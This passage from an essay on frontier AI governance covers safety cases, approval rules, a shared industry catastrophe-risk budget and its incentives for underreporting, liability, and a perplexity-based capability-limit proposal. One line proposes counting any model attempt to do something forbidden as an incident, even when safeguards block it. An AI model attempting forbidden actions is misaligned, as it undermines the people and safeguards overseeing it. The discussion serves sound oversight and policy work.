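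This would make it clearer when a pause ends, because work could resume only after named people had accepted an argument for it. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, though it didn't claim to have met the standard it described in September.

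The approval rule has the same weakness as the rest of the system, since all three people work for the developer. The blogger thezvi would add the board and some technical staff to the approvers. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if safeguards blocked it. This could give AI developers more to learn from than counting only the few attempts that succeed. Nuclear regulators count accident precursors for the same reason.

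Khlaaf and Myers West warn that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and stripped them of their meaning. In a regulated industry, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a set limit. If nobody has set a limit, the people writing the safety case can only argue that the system meets their own standard of safety.

### A risk budget shared by five developers

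Even a developer with a sensible limit would control only part of the danger. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each release carries an independent 0.1% risk of an irreversible catastrophe. The total for the year is:

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

Each company would see a risk of only 0.4% from its own releases. At the same pace, the total risk over ten years would be 18%.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would also be 2%. British regulators consider a risk to the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and this would be 200 times that limit. To keep the combined risk of all 20 releases within the limit, each could carry a risk of no more than 1 in 200,000.

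A year of 20 releases without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety, because the risk could still be as high as 14% per release, at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 150 years at the same rate.

The releases might not be independent. If all five companies relied on the same safety method, and the whole risk came from a single hidden flaw in it, the total could be as low as 0.1%. If competition led each company to test less, and the risk per release rose to 0.2%, the yearly total would be nearly 4%. Risk from training runs and internal use would add to any of these figures.

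To keep the total risk down, someone would have to set a budget for the whole industry and divide it. If the yearly limit were 0.1%, an equal split would give each of the five companies 0.02%, or 0.005% for each of its four releases. A sixth company would reduce everyone's share, giving the existing five a reason to keep newcomers out. Dividing the budget by release instead would reward companies for releasing more often. An auction would let the companies that valued a release most buy shares from the others, but the richest might buy most of the budget.

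Any of these methods would give companies an incentive to report low estimates. A company that reported a tenth of its true risk could release ten times as many models within its share, and nobody could detect the underreporting by counting catastrophes. So whoever divides the budget would also need to control the estimates, or at least check them.

A government could do this within one country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors. It considers liability for severe harm the hardest part to design, although the other duties depend on it for their force. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also want to connect safety documentation to liability, and their models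 include nuclear power and aviation software. Liability would work best for harms that a company could survive and pay for. It can't deter much when the damage exceeds the company's assets, or when the harm is so severe that no courts remain to award compensation.

The developers could also try to make a rule themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. But competitors who agree to release less may break competition law, which is one reason to prefer a government rule. A three-member body would also leave out other developers, including those in China.

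OpenAI's December proposal comes closest so far to a shared limit. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability level, and the levels could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. For the first level, it would judge safeguards mainly by whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

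Perplexity is a doubtful basis for a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published results with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity also doesn't measure how likely a disaster is, and two companies with equally capable models could have very different safeguards.

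The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It leaves society to decide how far AI should surpass people, which is close to Starr's division of labour, but it doesn't specify a body that could make the decision. It also doesn't add up the risk across companies, so all five developers could meet the standard with every release and together still expose the public to the full 2% a year.
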